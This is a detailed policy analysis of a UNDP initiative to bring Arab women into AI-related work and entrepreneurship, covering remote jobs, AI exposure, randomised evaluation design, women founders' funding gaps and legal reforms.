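Remote work spares women the commute, including the taxi fare and the risk of harassment. It also lets a woman in a small town apply to a firm in Dubai or Cairo. Aramburu and colleagues found that technology jobs offered more flexible hours and more work from home than other jobs, which makes them a sensible goal for women with care duties.

The best evidence that women want such jobs comes from India. For *Bringing Work Home* (2024), Lisa Ho, Suhani Jalota and Anahita Karandikar offered short-term data work to women in West Bengal. An office job was accepted by 15%, while 48% accepted a job they could do at home, at hours they chose and while looking after children. Many Arab women who are not looking for work might also accept a job that fitted around their other duties.

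The jobs still have to exist. The Indian researchers supplied the work, but a graduate of the initiative would have to find an employer or compete with freelancers around the world. She would need a reliable connection, a quiet room and a way to receive payment from abroad, which can be difficult in Syria or Yemen. If her family still expects her to do all the housework, working at home may lengthen her day.

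A randomised evaluation in El Salvador may offer evidence on whether training can bridge this gap. IPA's *Can an Online Job Training Program Increase Digital Skills and Employment Outcomes* describes the evaluation, which covers online training for young people amid rapid growth in remote-work platforms. No employment results from it had been found by early December 2026.

AI poses a newer problem for remote workers, because jobs done entirely on a screen, such as data entry, translation and simple design, are among the easiest for it to take over. Before training large numbers of women for this kind of work, the initiative should find employers who expect to need it in two years.

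### What AI may do to women's jobs

Women are about twice as likely as men to work in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. In *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), the ILO estimated that 4.7% of employed women worldwide were in its highest category of exposure, compared with 2.4% of men. In high-income countries the shares were 9.6% and 3.5%. Much of the difference comes from clerical jobs, because women hold many of them and AI can do a large part of the work.

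To measure exposure, the ILO's researchers scored the tasks in each occupation by how far generative AI could perform them. An exposed job is not necessarily about to disappear. A firm may use AI to replace a clerk, or keep her and give her different work. The estimates predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish longer tasks without help, so exposure is probably higher now.

Applying the worldwide share to the roughly 28 million women in the Arab labour force gives about 1.3 million. This estimate is very rough, because the region's mix of occupations differs from the world's and the 28 million includes women looking for work. Even so, far more women may need to adapt to AI in their present jobs than the initiative has places for.

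Many of the region's graduates have trained for work exposed to AI. In the Jordanian trial, 43% of the women had studied administration and finance, in subjects such as accounting and electronic administration. Another 24% had studied medical assistance, including nursing, which AI can't easily take over because much of it is physical. An AI course could help nurses spend less time on paperwork, but accountants may need one to keep up as their occupation shrinks.

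The American evidence is worrying for new graduates. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline.

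Other causes could produce the same pattern, since young people often do badly when firms cut back on hiring, whether or not AI is involved. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore compares recent changes with earlier American recessions. It takes the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracts the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. It also separates hiring from departures, because a firm can shrink its young workforce without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing those who leave.

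A hiring freeze would hurt the initiative's younger learners most. Employers may favour their CVs in an experiment because they know AI, but fewer firms may want a junior assistant at all. Experienced women could be better placed because they can check the AI's work in a field they know.

The initiative should therefore combine AI training with work experience wherever it can. Short paid placements would cost more than lessons alone, and the Jordanian vouchers show that the jobs may end with the subsidy. But if a woman completed useful projects with AI during a placement, that would at least test whether AI can make her work worth a full wage.

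### How the initiative could measure its effect

Counting the learners who find jobs would greatly exaggerate the programme's effect. In the Polish mentoring trial, 61% of the women who received a mentor found technology jobs within a year, compared with 46% of the women whom mentors had chosen but who lost the lottery. Crediting mentoring with all the jobs, rather than the 15-percentage-point difference, would have overstated its effect about fourfold.

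A lottery solves this problem wherever suitable applicants outnumber places. The partners would first check who was eligible, record each woman's work, education and family situation, and then draw names by computer. They would later ask winners and losers the same survey questions, and the difference in employment would measure the effect of being offered a place. A lottery is also fairer than admitting whoever applies first.

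The partners would learn more about whether training leads to paid work by drawing lots for the scarce parts of the programme, such as tutors, projects, mentors and paid placements, while letting all the women take the basic lessons. A lottery for the basic online course would be less useful, because women who lost could take a similar free course elsewhere.

#### How many women the trial would need

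Suppose 20% of the women without a place would have a job a year later, and the partners want to detect a rise to 25%. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of women needed in each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)²

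The first bracket comes from the chosen risk of a false alarm (1.96) and the chosen power (0.84). The second measures how much employment varies by chance within the groups, and the last term is the square of the effect. This gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 women per group. If the partners could not reach one in five women for the final survey, they would need to start with about 1,375 per group, or 2,750 in total.

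This calculation assumes that the offer of a place raises employment by five points on average. If only women who finish the course gain those five points, the average effect of the offer is smaller and the trial must be much larger:

| Share of women offered a place who finish | Average effect of the offer | Women needed per group, before losses to follow-up |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 5 points | about 1,100 |
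| 60% | 3 points | about 2,900 |
| 31% | 1.55 points | about 10,700 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | about 101,000 |

At a 10% completion rate, each group would need more women than the entire initiative. A well-supported course that most women finish is therefore both more likely to help and easier to evaluate. Comparing only the women who finish with those who lost the lottery would not solve the problem, because finishers may be more determined or have more free time.

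With these numbers, the partners could estimate a single effect for the whole programme. To measure the effect separately in Egypt and Jordan, they would need about 1,100 women per group in each country. They could begin with two or three countries where they expect many applicants and can reach women reliably by telephone.

#### What to ask, and when

The surveys should record whether each woman works, how many hours, what she earns and whether she works from home. They should also record whether she had a job before the course, to distinguish a first job from a better one. LinkedIn profiles worked well for Polish technology workers but would miss many Arab women. Social security records would also miss many, since UNDP reports that 90% of young workers in the region are in the informal sector.

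Surveys after six, 12 and 24 months would show whether any gains lasted. The Jordanian vouchers would have looked very successful after six months. To have two-year results before the initiative ends in late 2029, the first women in the trial would need to finish their training by the autumn of 2027.

Even a fair lottery can overstate a programme's effect if the winners take jobs that the losers would otherwise have had. Groh and colleagues suspected this had happened outside Amman, where it may explain the voucher's remaining effect of 8.5 points. The partners could check by offering places to half the applicants in some towns and to none in others. If women who lost the lottery did worse than similar applicants in towns with no places, the programme would have redistributed some jobs rather than added them.

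## Can the start-up track bring money to women founders?

The start-up track could help some women build lasting businesses, but mentoring and small grants alone are unlikely to bring them much more investment. UNDP plans to support 1,000 women and about 200 ventures, but has not published the size of the grants. Start-ups with only women founders raised about $17 million in the first eleven months of 2026, or 0.4% of the regional total. In Nigeria, grants of about $50,000 helped many firms survive and hire. Accelerators in emerging markets have a weaker record with women, as men who attended them later raised far more than women who did.

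### What UNDP plans to offer

UNDP lists four kinds of support: accelerator groups, mentors, seed grants and "biannual Financing Exhibitions". A seed grant is a small sum given to a new company without requiring repayment or a share in the company. UNDP does not explain the exhibitions, but they are presumably events where founders present their companies to investors. Two a year would make six over the programme, with about 33 ventures at each if every venture took part once.

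No grant size was public by early December 2026. At $5,000 each, 200 grants would cost $1 million, and at $50,000 they would cost $10 million. A $5,000 grant might pay for registration, software and a first batch of advertising, while a founder in Cairo or Tunis could employ several people for a year with $50,000.

UNDP also hasn't said whether a venture's founders must all be women or whether one woman among several men is enough. The choice matters because the two kinds of venture raise very different amounts of money.

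### Where the $3 million figure comes from

To justify the track, UNDP writes that women-led start-ups in the region raised $3 million in July 2025, while men-led ones raised $774 million. Both numbers match Wamda's *MENA startup funding soars to $783 million in July 2025* (2025). Wamda is an investment company and news site that counts publicly announced deals across the Middle East and North Africa.

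The figures are accurate, but July 2025 was an unusual month. Two companies, the grocery app Ninja and the contact-lens developer XPANCEO, each raised about $250 million, together nearly two-thirds of the month's total. Without them, men would have raised about $274 million. UNDP also left out companies founded by women and men together, which raised $5.8 million.

Women founders did much better over the full year than in July. Wamda's *2025 Year in Review* puts their total funding at $167.8 million, an average of $14 million a month. Their share of all funding was 0.4% in July but 2.2% for the year, up from 1.2% in 2024.

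A few deals also accounted for much of the good result. Women-only start-ups raised $84.5 million in the first half of 2025, and three Saudi companies received $60 million of it, according to Wamda's *MENA startup investment hits $2.1 billion in H1 2025, up 134% YoY* (2025). In December, women raised only $116,000 (Wamda, 2026). Figures for a single month can therefore make the gap look much smaller or much larger than it was.

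Women founders' funding then collapsed to $2.5 million in the first half of 2026 (Abdel Azim, 2026, *MENA startups raise $1.7 billion in H1 2026 despite regional uncertainty*). It rose to $12.7 million in the third quarter (Abdel Azim, 2026, *MENA startup funding jumps to $1.65 billion in Q3*). Two deals in August supplied two-thirds of that (Abdel Azim, 2026, *MENA startup funding jumps to $375 million in August 2026*).

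The regional total recovered in November, but women received only $1.6 million of it, according to Abdel Azim's *MENA startup funding surges to $681 million as Saudi Arabia drives recovery* (2026). Mixed teams raised $52.3 million that month, nearly all of which probably went to the payments company Ziina, which closed a $52 million round.

| Period | Women only | Mixed teams | Men only | Women-only share |
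|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July 2025 | $3M | $5.8M | $774.5M | 0.4% |
| All of 2025 | $167.8M | $256M | about $7B | 2.2% |
| January–June 2026 | $2.5M | roughly $85M | $1.6B | 0.14% |
| July–September 2026 | $12.7M | $15.9M | $1.62B | 0.8% |
| October 2026 | at most $0.2M | at most $0.2M | $39.8M | at most 0.5% |
| November 2026 | $1.6M | $52.3M | $627.2M | 0.2% |
| January–November 2026 | about $17M | roughly $150M | about $3.9B | 0.4% |

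The smallest numbers may be estimates, because Wamda enters $100,000 when a young company does not disclose what it raised. In October, two start-ups with at least one woman founder raised $200,000 between them, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *MENA startup funding plunges 96% to $40 million in October 2026*, and two such estimates would equal exactly that amount. If women keep their deals private more often than men do, Wamda's totals understate what women raise.

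Other trackers also count differently. For the first half of 2026, the data company MAGNiTT found $1.35 billion in start-up investment, as reported in Arab News' *Regional conflict drags MENA startup funding down 22%* (2026), while Wamda found $1.7 billion. This difference would not change the conclusion that women receive very little, but the organisers should use one source and full-year figures to measure progress.

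Any such measure should report mixed teams of women and men separately. In the United States, all-women teams took about 2% of venture capital in 2022, similar to their share of Arab funding in 2025. With mixed teams included, the American share was 18.4%, according to Fortune (2026). In the Middle East and North Africa, women-only and mixed teams together took 5.6% in 2025. The region therefore differs from the United States mainly in the smaller share of funding that goes to mixed teams.

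### Why women raise so little

Women-only start-ups raise less than men-only ones because they close fewer deals and their deals are smaller on average. In 2026, men-only start-ups raised about 230 times as much as women-only ones. They closed 378 deals against 34, about 11 times as many, and their average deal was about 21 times as large, at $10.2 million against $490,000. These figures exclude October, for which Wamda did not separate women-only from mixed teams.

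Four very large deals inflate the men's average. Three Saudi financial companies raised $762.5 million in September, according to *MENA startup funding surges to $1.1 billion in September 2026* (Abdel Azim, 2026), and the transport company Moove raised $250 million in August. Without those deals, the average for men in the third quarter was about $5.4 million. The average for women was $0.8 million, still about a seventh as much.

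#### Fewer women founders

Women in the Arab States are half as likely as men to be entrepreneurs, according to *Women Innovators Inspire at 4YFN 2024* (Colville and Wolverton, 2024). In a population with equal numbers of women and men, about a third of entrepreneurs would therefore be women. But women-only start-ups closed about 8% of the deals in 2026 and mixed teams about 7%, so a shortage of women entrepreneurs can't explain the whole gap in deals.

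Most businesses never look for venture capital, which is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. In *Why MENA Female-Founded Startups Still Struggle to Access Capital*, Hancock (2026) cites a survey by the internet company GoDaddy in which women owned 51% of the region's small businesses. A hairdresser with a website would count in that survey but probably wouldn't want an investor. To distinguish a lack of women founders from a lack of investor interest, researchers would need to know how many women asked for investment and were refused. No such count has been found for the region.

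#### Different sectors

Investors in the region favour financial technology, which took 58% of start-up funding in 2025. Education and health companies together raised about $96 million, or 1.3%. Many of the founders UNDP has mentored work in these two fields. Wamda does not break its sector figures down by gender, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap this explains.

Financial companies also borrow large sums to lend to customers. Tamara, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, accounted for $2.4 billion of the $7.5 billion total for 2025, and debt of all kinds made up $4 billion. If none of the women's funding was debt, which is the most favourable assumption, women founders still received only 4.8% of the non-debt funding.

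AI companies raised $147.5 million in 2025, much less than the attention they receive might suggest, and three-quarters of it went to the UAE. Among start-ups of every kind, those in Saudi Arabia and the UAE received almost 90% of the capital raised in the first nine months of 2026 (Clowes, 2026, *UAE and Saudi Arabia account for almost 90% of $2.98 billion*). A woman with an AI company in Jordan or Tunisia will have few local investors to approach, however good her company is.

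#### Smaller requests

Public data cover the funding founders received but not what they asked for. Lucy Chow, an investor in the UAE, told Hancock that many women fund their companies from other income. A founder may do this to keep control, in which case she doesn't need help, or because she expects investors to refuse, in which case an introduction might help.

Young companies ask for less, but that explains only part of the gap. Early-stage companies of all kinds raised an average of $2.6 million in the first half of 2026. Women-only start-ups averaged about $180,000, though some of those sums are probably Wamda's estimates.

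#### Investor bias

Chow argues that male-dominated networks determine which companies Gulf investors hear about. Basil Moftah of Key Capital, a Dubai investment firm, told Hancock that bias surely affects who gets funded. Hancock also cites figures from Founders Forum Group, a British business network, showing that venture capital firms with at least one woman partner are 2.3 times as likely as others to back women. This correlation may not be causal, because such firms may specialise in fields where more women start companies.

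Research mainly on American investors offers stronger but mixed evidence. For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, the economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev sent 80,000 emails about invented start-ups to 28,000 investors. Messages signed with a woman's name drew 9% more interested replies than identical ones with a man's name, but an interested reply doesn't commit an investor to funding a start-up.

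In *Are Early Stage Investors Biased Against Women?* (2020), Michael Ewens and Richard Townsend studied real companies on the fundraising site AngelList and found that male investors showed less interest in companies led by women than in similar ones led by men, while female investors did not. Bias may therefore matter more when an investor chooses a company than when a founder first makes contact. If Arab investors behave the same way, exhibitions could lead to many conversations for women founders but few investments. Laws and bank rules that limit women's access to credit may widen the gap.

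### Do accelerators help women raise money?

Cash and office space may achieve little for a start-up without close guidance. Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator, gave founders from many countries about $40,000 each and shared office space, and took no equity. It also offered about a fifth of them a more intensive programme with mentors, regular meetings about their goals and introductions to useful contacts.

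In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee compared applicants who had scored just above the cut-off for a place with those just below it. The two groups should have been almost equally promising, so later differences probably came from the programme. They found no evidence that cash and office space alone improved a company's performance. Companies that also received intensive guidance raised more money and grew more.

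This is encouraging for UNDP's plan to combine grants with mentors. But every company in the intensive programme also received the cash, so the results don't show that guidance would work without money. They also come from applicants near the cut-off, and the strongest founders may need less help.

Accelerators can also widen the funding gap between women and men. *Venture Capital and the Gender Financing Gap* (2020), by the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, and the American accelerator Village Capital, examined start-ups in emerging markets. After taking part in an accelerator, start-ups led by men raised about 2.6 times as much money by selling shares as those led by women.

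Women in a women-only programme don't compete with men for places and mentors, but graduates still have to compete with men for investors' money. The partners could address this by asking investors to commit a sum before each exhibition and to judge every company by the same written questions. Without such a commitment, an exhibition might produce little more than contacts.

Standard Chartered bank's accelerator for women has supported 61 start-ups in the UAE, one of which, the biotechnology company Biosapien, raised $7 million, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE women tech founders vie for accelerator boost*. In the 2025 group, 83% of participants reported measurable improvements. However, Biosapien might have raised the money without the programme, and the newspaper gives no figures for similar companies that did not take part.

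The bank's terms are more useful as a model. Standard Chartered's *Here to support your business* offers up to $150,000 without taking shares, though it is unclear whether one company could receive the full amount. Mixed teams can apply, but every team needs at least one woman founder, a year in operation and a basic working product. If UNDP's track adopted the same rules, it would become much more selective, and women with only an idea would be ineligible.

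The Academy of Women Entrepreneurs, a training programme that the US State Department created, reports larger totals. Its participants' businesses in the UAE raised $9.2 million and created 524 jobs in four years, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *AWE 5.0 and startAD’s Impact Hub for Emirati Women Achievers*. These totals have no comparison group either.

### What large grants achieved in Nigeria

The best evidence for giving founders money comes from YouWiN!, a national business plan competition in Nigeria. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), the World Bank economist David McKenzie studied about 700 winners whom the organisers had chosen by lottery from good applicants. Each received about $50,000 in stages.

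The effects of winning were very large for a business programme. Three years after applying, winners who had applied to start a new business were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running a firm and 23 points more likely to employ at least ten people. For applicants who already had a business, winning raised its chance of survival by 20 points and its chance of having at least ten workers by 21 points.

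The results from Chile and Nigeria seem to contradict each other, since founders in both countries received similar amounts. The explanation may be that Start-Up Chile attracted internationally mobile founders who could often find money elsewhere. In Nigeria, bank loans were scarce and $50,000 bought far more equipment and labour. If so, grants should help most in countries such as Egypt, Sudan or Yemen, and least in the UAE, where investors are plentiful.

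Most of the Nigerian applicants were men, so the results are less certain for women. A woman may also have to share a grant with her family or spend it on household needs. The organisers could reduce this risk by paying in stages, as YouWiN! did, or by buying equipment directly.

The trial also suggests that the track could aim to create jobs as well as attract investment. Few of the Nigerian winners built companies that attract venture capital, but many became solid employers. For example, a clinic in Amman that uses AI to schedule patients might employ 12 people and never interest an investor. UNDP would count that clinic as a failure if it judged ventures only by the investment they raised.

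### Can an AI adviser replace a mentor?

AI advice costs almost nothing per founder, so it could reach all 1,000 women. But in a five-month trial in Kenya, it helped some businesses and harmed others. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners a WhatsApp adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide.

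On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. One possible reason, based on the conversation logs, is that struggling owners asked for help with harder problems, for which general advice was less useful or riskier to follow.

Current models are far better than GPT-4 and may give struggling owners better advice. But even good advice can fail if the owner can't afford to act on it or didn't tell the AI an important fact. A human mentor could review the AI's larger recommendations, such as taking a loan or changing suppliers, before a founder acts on them.

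A newer trial suggests that founders gain more when they learn where to use AI in their companies. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 start-ups and showed a randomly chosen group of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the comparison group. They also needed nearly 40% less outside capital.

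These were fast-growing technology companies, so a new venture in Baghdad may not gain as much. Still, the result matters for the size of the grants, because $10,000 may go further than it would have a few years ago if a founder has AI agents to write much of her software. The grant will help less with costs that AI can't reduce, such as stock, rent or a licence.

### What became of UNDP's earlier start-ups?

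UNDP has run a smaller version of this track. Its Women Innovators Programme began in 2021 with 4YFN, the start-up arm of the mobile industry association GSMA. Colville and Wolverton reported that by March 2024 it had supported 80 start-ups from 16 countries with more than 700 hours of individual mentoring, which is about nine hours per start-up. Founders could also attend classes, practise their presentations and meet investors at an annual event.

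Each start-up seems to have received less mentoring as the programme grew. The first two rounds provided more than 500 hours in total, according to UNDP (2023). The third supported 30 women from 13 countries, according to 4YFN's *Women Innovators Programme*, which leaves about 50 start-ups for the first two. Those start-ups received about ten hours each, compared with about seven in the third round.

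UNDP published no figures on how many of the 80 companies survived, hired staff or raised money, and no later account of them had been found by early December 2026. Eleven founders travelled to Barcelona for the mobile industry's annual congress in 2023. One of them, Doreen Toutikian from Lebanon, called the trip "the opportunity of a lifetime". Four presented their companies there in 2024, including Sana Hawasly, whose company Daraty teaches electronics to children in Syria.

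These accounts show that UNDP can find women founders in difficult places, including Libya, Sudan and Yemen, but not that nine hours of mentoring and a presentation brought the founders any investment. UNDP still has the names of all 80 start-ups and could survey them before it designs the new track. Even a count of those still trading would help, and the founders could say which parts of the programme were useful.

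The new track is two and a half times as large as the earlier programme, with about 200 ventures over three years, and it adds grants. The earlier programme's third round had 40 mentors for 30 women. At that ratio, the new track's roughly 67 ventures a year would need about 90 mentors, preferably Arabic speakers who know the local market.

The track would also produce more companies a year than the number of women-only start-ups that the region's investors now fund. Those start-ups closed at most 36 deals in the first eleven months of 2026. If all 67 of the track's ventures each year had only women founders and wanted venture capital, investors would have to make roughly three times as many such deals to fund them all without backing fewer of the others.

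### Training for founders in the UAE

The UAE already has a separate AI course for women with businesses. The Khalifa Fund, an Abu Dhabi body that supports small companies, and the Emirates Businesswomen Council launched it in June 2026 at the coding school 42 Abu Dhabi, as Aletihad reported. In November they held a second course in Ajman for 25 women from across the country, according to Emarat Al Youm. This course is part of the programme's first level, so more advanced courses may follow.

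Neither newspaper mentions grants or investors, and the AI Office is not among the organisers. The initiative could use the course as the teaching part of its own track in the UAE and save its grants for countries with less money. To teach 1,000 women, the organisers would need to run 40 courses of this size.

### How to test the grants

The partners can't expect 200 ventures to change the regional funding figures, but they can test whether their grants work. They could select 400 suitable companies, give all of them basic training and award the 200 grants by lottery. With 200 companies in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to about 64%. The gains in Nigeria were larger, though smaller grants would probably have smaller effects.

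Follow-up surveys should cover sales, profit and staff as well as investment. They should also record whether each founder sought investment, how much she asked for and how many investors turned her down. This would supply the missing evidence on why women raise so little.

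## What can the policy and data track change?

The policy and data track could improve the region's statistics and help willing governments write better rules, but it can't change any country's laws by itself. UNDP promises annual data reports, model policies and national policy discussions, but has not published which laws or problems they will cover. Many countries in the region still limit women's work by law, and enforcement of women's rights is weak. This work can also be slow. Nine months after the launch of UNDP's last model policy for Arab governments, some governments had only begun to plan how to use it.

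### Who would have to act

Each of the track's three outputs depends on organisations outside the initiative. UNDP has given no examples, so those below are only illustrations.

| Output | What it could contain | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Annual regional data report | Women's share of software jobs in each country | Statistical offices, by collecting and releasing the figures |
| Model policy | A draft rule on working from home | A labour ministry to adapt it, a parliament or ruler to enact it, and inspectors to enforce it |
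| National policy dialogue | A meeting about loans for women founders | The central bank and commercial banks, by changing how they lend |

Neither UNDP nor the UAE can make another government take any of these steps. A model policy may also need different changes in each country, because a rule that a minister can issue alone in one country may require a new law in another.

The launch report in Al Bayan describes the track only as work on policies and institutions that encourage women to join the AI economy, and does not mention data reports. At the launch, Ali Ahmad of UNDP added the aim of involving more women in making policy. Women now hold only 17.4% of seats in the region's lower houses of parliament and an estimated 12% of top public-sector posts, according to UNDP.

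The schedule is tight too. If the first data report appears in late 2027, it can only describe the starting point. Only the second could measure any change, which would leave governments about a year to respond before the initiative ends. Even one dialogue in each of the 20 countries would mean about seven a year.

### The missing figures on women

UNDP acknowledges "significant data gaps" in the region, especially on women's empowerment. Rich countries have them too. The World Bank's *United Arab Emirates Gender Data Landscape* (2026) reports that women made up 46.3% of the UAE's STEM graduates in 2024 and 23.5% of its senior and middle managers in 2022. But it has no regional average for either measure, and no figure for the share of UAE firms with women among their owners.

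The best figures on women in AI jobs cover only Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and none comes from a national statistical office. An annual report that merely collected these figures and Wamda's start-up funding totals would add little.

Statistical offices could fill part of the gap cheaply, because their labour force surveys already record each person's sex and occupation. The offices could report how many software developers are women. They would need an extra question to identify those who work on AI, because the international list of occupations that most of them use dates from 2008 and has no category for AI specialists.

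Small samples are a harder problem. Suppose a national survey includes 200 software developers, of whom 60 are women. The estimated share is 30%, but the margin of error is more than six percentage points, so the survey could not reliably detect a real rise of one or two points in a year. Reducing the margin to two points would require about 2,000 developers. Countries could combine several years of surveys, or use social security records, which cover far more people in formal technology jobs.

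Credit data would be easier to improve. A central bank could require banks to report how many women and men apply for business loans, how much they request and how many get one. This would show whether women receive few loans because banks refuse them or because they don't apply, two problems that need different policies. It is also unclear which of these problems explains why women receive little venture capital.

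The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law* project already compares legislation in 190 economies and is collecting data for its 2027 edition, so UNDP has less reason to gather its own data on laws.

### How the region's laws compare

The World Bank gives each economy separate scores out of 100 for its laws, for the policies and institutions that support them, and for how well legal experts think the laws are enforced. Each score is a simple average across ten topics, so pension rules count as much as rules on pay.

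The 2026 scores for Jordan come from Al-Anbat News, a Jordanian newspaper, and the others from the World Bank:

| | Laws | Supporting policies | Enforcement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UAE | 53.6 | 37 | too few expert replies |
| Jordan | 52.5 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 43.2 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| World | 67 | 47 | 53 |

The regional average for laws is slightly higher than it would be for the Arab States alone, because the World Bank includes Malta in the region, and Malta scores above the world average. Djibouti has the region's highest score for enforcement, at 52, and Syria and Yemen have the lowest.

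The UAE scored 82.5 in the 2024 edition, according to Gulf News' *Emirati women drive national growth, topping Arab world in working hours*. The World Bank has since changed the index, so the later score does not mean that the UAE's laws became much worse. But the World Bank did record one step backwards between October 2023 and October 2025, when the UAE restricted women's right to choose where to live. The restriction could affect a graduate whose best job offer is in another city, and it makes the UAE a less obvious model for other countries.

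#### Work and pay

Egypt improved its laws more than any other country in the 2026 edition. Its score rose from 38.75 to 48.50, mainly because of a new labour law in 2025, according to SceneNow's *Egypt Rises 10 Places in World Bank's Women, Business & the Law*. EnterpriseAM's *World Bank ranks Egypt most improved in women's legal rights* (2026) reports that the law removed limits on night work and on jobs the state considered hazardous. The law also requires equal pay for work of equal value. Some restrictions remain, including on certain energy jobs.

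A woman who monitors computer systems can now take a night shift, which could help her get a technical job. She can also ask to work from home or at different hours. Jordan introduced a similar right, but in both countries employers can refuse the request. A model policy could add a deadline for the employer's answer and a list of acceptable reasons for refusing.

Egypt also extended paid maternity leave from 90 to 120 days and gave fathers one day. Longer leave helps mothers keep their jobs, but such a large gap between parents may make some employers more reluctant to hire young women, especially if the firm pays part of the cost. The UAE divides leave more evenly but gives mothers much less. According to Fast Company Middle East, mothers there get 60 days of maternity leave, up from 45, and each parent gets five days of paid parental leave.

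Labour laws like these mostly help women with formal contracts. Most of the region's young workers are in the informal sector, so many of the initiative's younger learners could gain little from these laws.

#### Childcare

Childcare is among the region's weakest areas. The World Bank gives the Middle East and North Africa 19.4 out of 100 for policies that support childcare, and experts rate enforcement of childcare laws at 23.9% of its full potential. Saudi Arabia does better than most, with a clear procedure for parents seeking financial help and published reports on the quality of care.

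Poor countries can't easily copy this. Low-income economies have only 1% of the childcare support that the World Bank looks for, according to its *Women's Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half-Enforced Globally* (2026). A model law for Yemen or Sudan would therefore need funding as well as good wording.

#### Credit

The World Bank found that nearly every country lets women start a business on the same legal terms as men, but only about half promote equal access to credit. Saudi Arabia prohibits sex discrimination in financial services, according to the Saudi women's organisation Alnahda.

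Even with that ban, a bank may apply the same rule to everyone and still refuse a woman a loan because she owns no property to offer as security. In the older edition of the index that Alnahda cites, Saudi Arabia scored 100 for entrepreneurship but only 40 for assets, which covers property and inheritance. Policies that let founders borrow against equipment or signed contracts could help more than another ban on discrimination.

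Women may also have less of their own money to invest. In the UAE in 2021, 4.1% of women had saved money at a financial institution, compared with 13.2% of men, although women were slightly more likely than men to have a bank account (86.7% compared with 85.4%).

### Do better laws bring more women into work?

The World Bank reports that countries with higher scores tend to have more women in the labour force, but this is a loose correlation. Jordan and the UAE have almost the same score for their laws, and Jordan's score for supporting policies is nearly twice as high, yet women in the UAE are more than three times as likely to be in the labour force. The UAE has far more jobs, and many women move there to work.

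Jordan also has full marks for pay and entrepreneurship, but equal pay doesn't help women who can't find a job. It is too early to tell whether Egypt's recent law has raised women's employment.

Saudi Arabia is the most encouraging example. Women's participation there has nearly doubled since 2010. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Leads Region in Women's Empowerment, Records Strongest Global Progress* credits the rise to legal reform and two programmes that help working women, Wusool with transport and Qurrah with childcare.

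The Saudi government made many changes at about the same time, so nobody can credit the rise to any one of them. Still, the changes included both new legal rights and practical help with commuting and childcare, and a model policy that covers only legal rights would leave out the practical help.

### Targets for women in national AI strategies

A national AI strategy is an obvious place for a government to commit to training and hiring women. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims for more than 20,000 data and AI specialists by 2030. Egypt's second strategy, from 2025, aims for 30,000 AI specialists by 2030. The UAE's strategy for 2031 includes attracting and training talent among its eight objectives.

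A government can reach a total like these without changing women's share of the field. Women made up 27% of Saudi Arabia's AI workforce in 2022. If that share stayed the same, about 5,400 of its 20,000 specialists would be women. Meeting a 40% target would raise that number to 8,000. The first data report could list which of the 20 governments have set a separate target for women, what each target counts and which ministry is responsible for it. This would cost little and would give each national dialogue a specific subject.

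Saudi Arabia has already used a target of this kind for employment in general. Its Vision 2030 plan originally aimed for 30% of women to be in the labour force, and the government raised the goal to 40% in 2023 after passing that level. A target for AI jobs would need similar support. Otherwise a ministry might meet it by giving existing staff new titles or by counting women who had taken a three-hour course as specialists.

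### What became of UNDP's last model policy

UNDP has written a model policy for the same region. In November 2024, it announced a plan with the telecoms company Ooredoo to develop common guidance on digital policy (UNDP, 2024). Gulf Times reported that they would test the guidance in one country first. UNDP, Ooredoo and Qatar's communications ministry launched the result, the Digital Policy Framework for the Arab States, in November 2025.

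UNDP and Ooredoo's *Digital Policy Framework for The Arab States* (2025) covers networks, data systems and digital services, including AI. A government uses the framework's indicators to find its level of development, then chooses from examples of what other countries have done. The framework does not prescribe any measure, and its indicators are guides rather than requirements. Any government can therefore accept it easily, even without changing anything.

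Its advice on AI is very general. Countries starting to adopt AI should write a national strategy, and more advanced ones could create an AI authority, set safeguards according to risk and offer training in skills such as prompting. Its main audience is lower- and middle-income Arab countries, but its only Arab examples are Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, and a ministry in Sudan could not afford most of what those Gulf countries have done.

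The chapter on AI and digital services lists five indicators, from a country's readiness for AI to its spending on agricultural research, and none concerns women. Reporting figures separately for women and men could change a country's diagnosis. For example, the framework classes internet use below 65% as basic and from 65% to 85% as moderate. The region as a whole is moderate, with 70% of people online, but it would be basic for women, at 64%, and moderate for men, at 75%.

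#### The Doha forum

Officials met in Doha in September 2026 to begin putting the framework into practice. Ministers from Palestine, Lebanon and Libya and a senior adviser to Iraq's prime minister took part in the main discussion, according to UNDP (2026). Participating countries learned how to assess themselves, chose priorities for reform and started work on national plans. UNDP did not name any country that had finished a plan or changed a law because of the framework.

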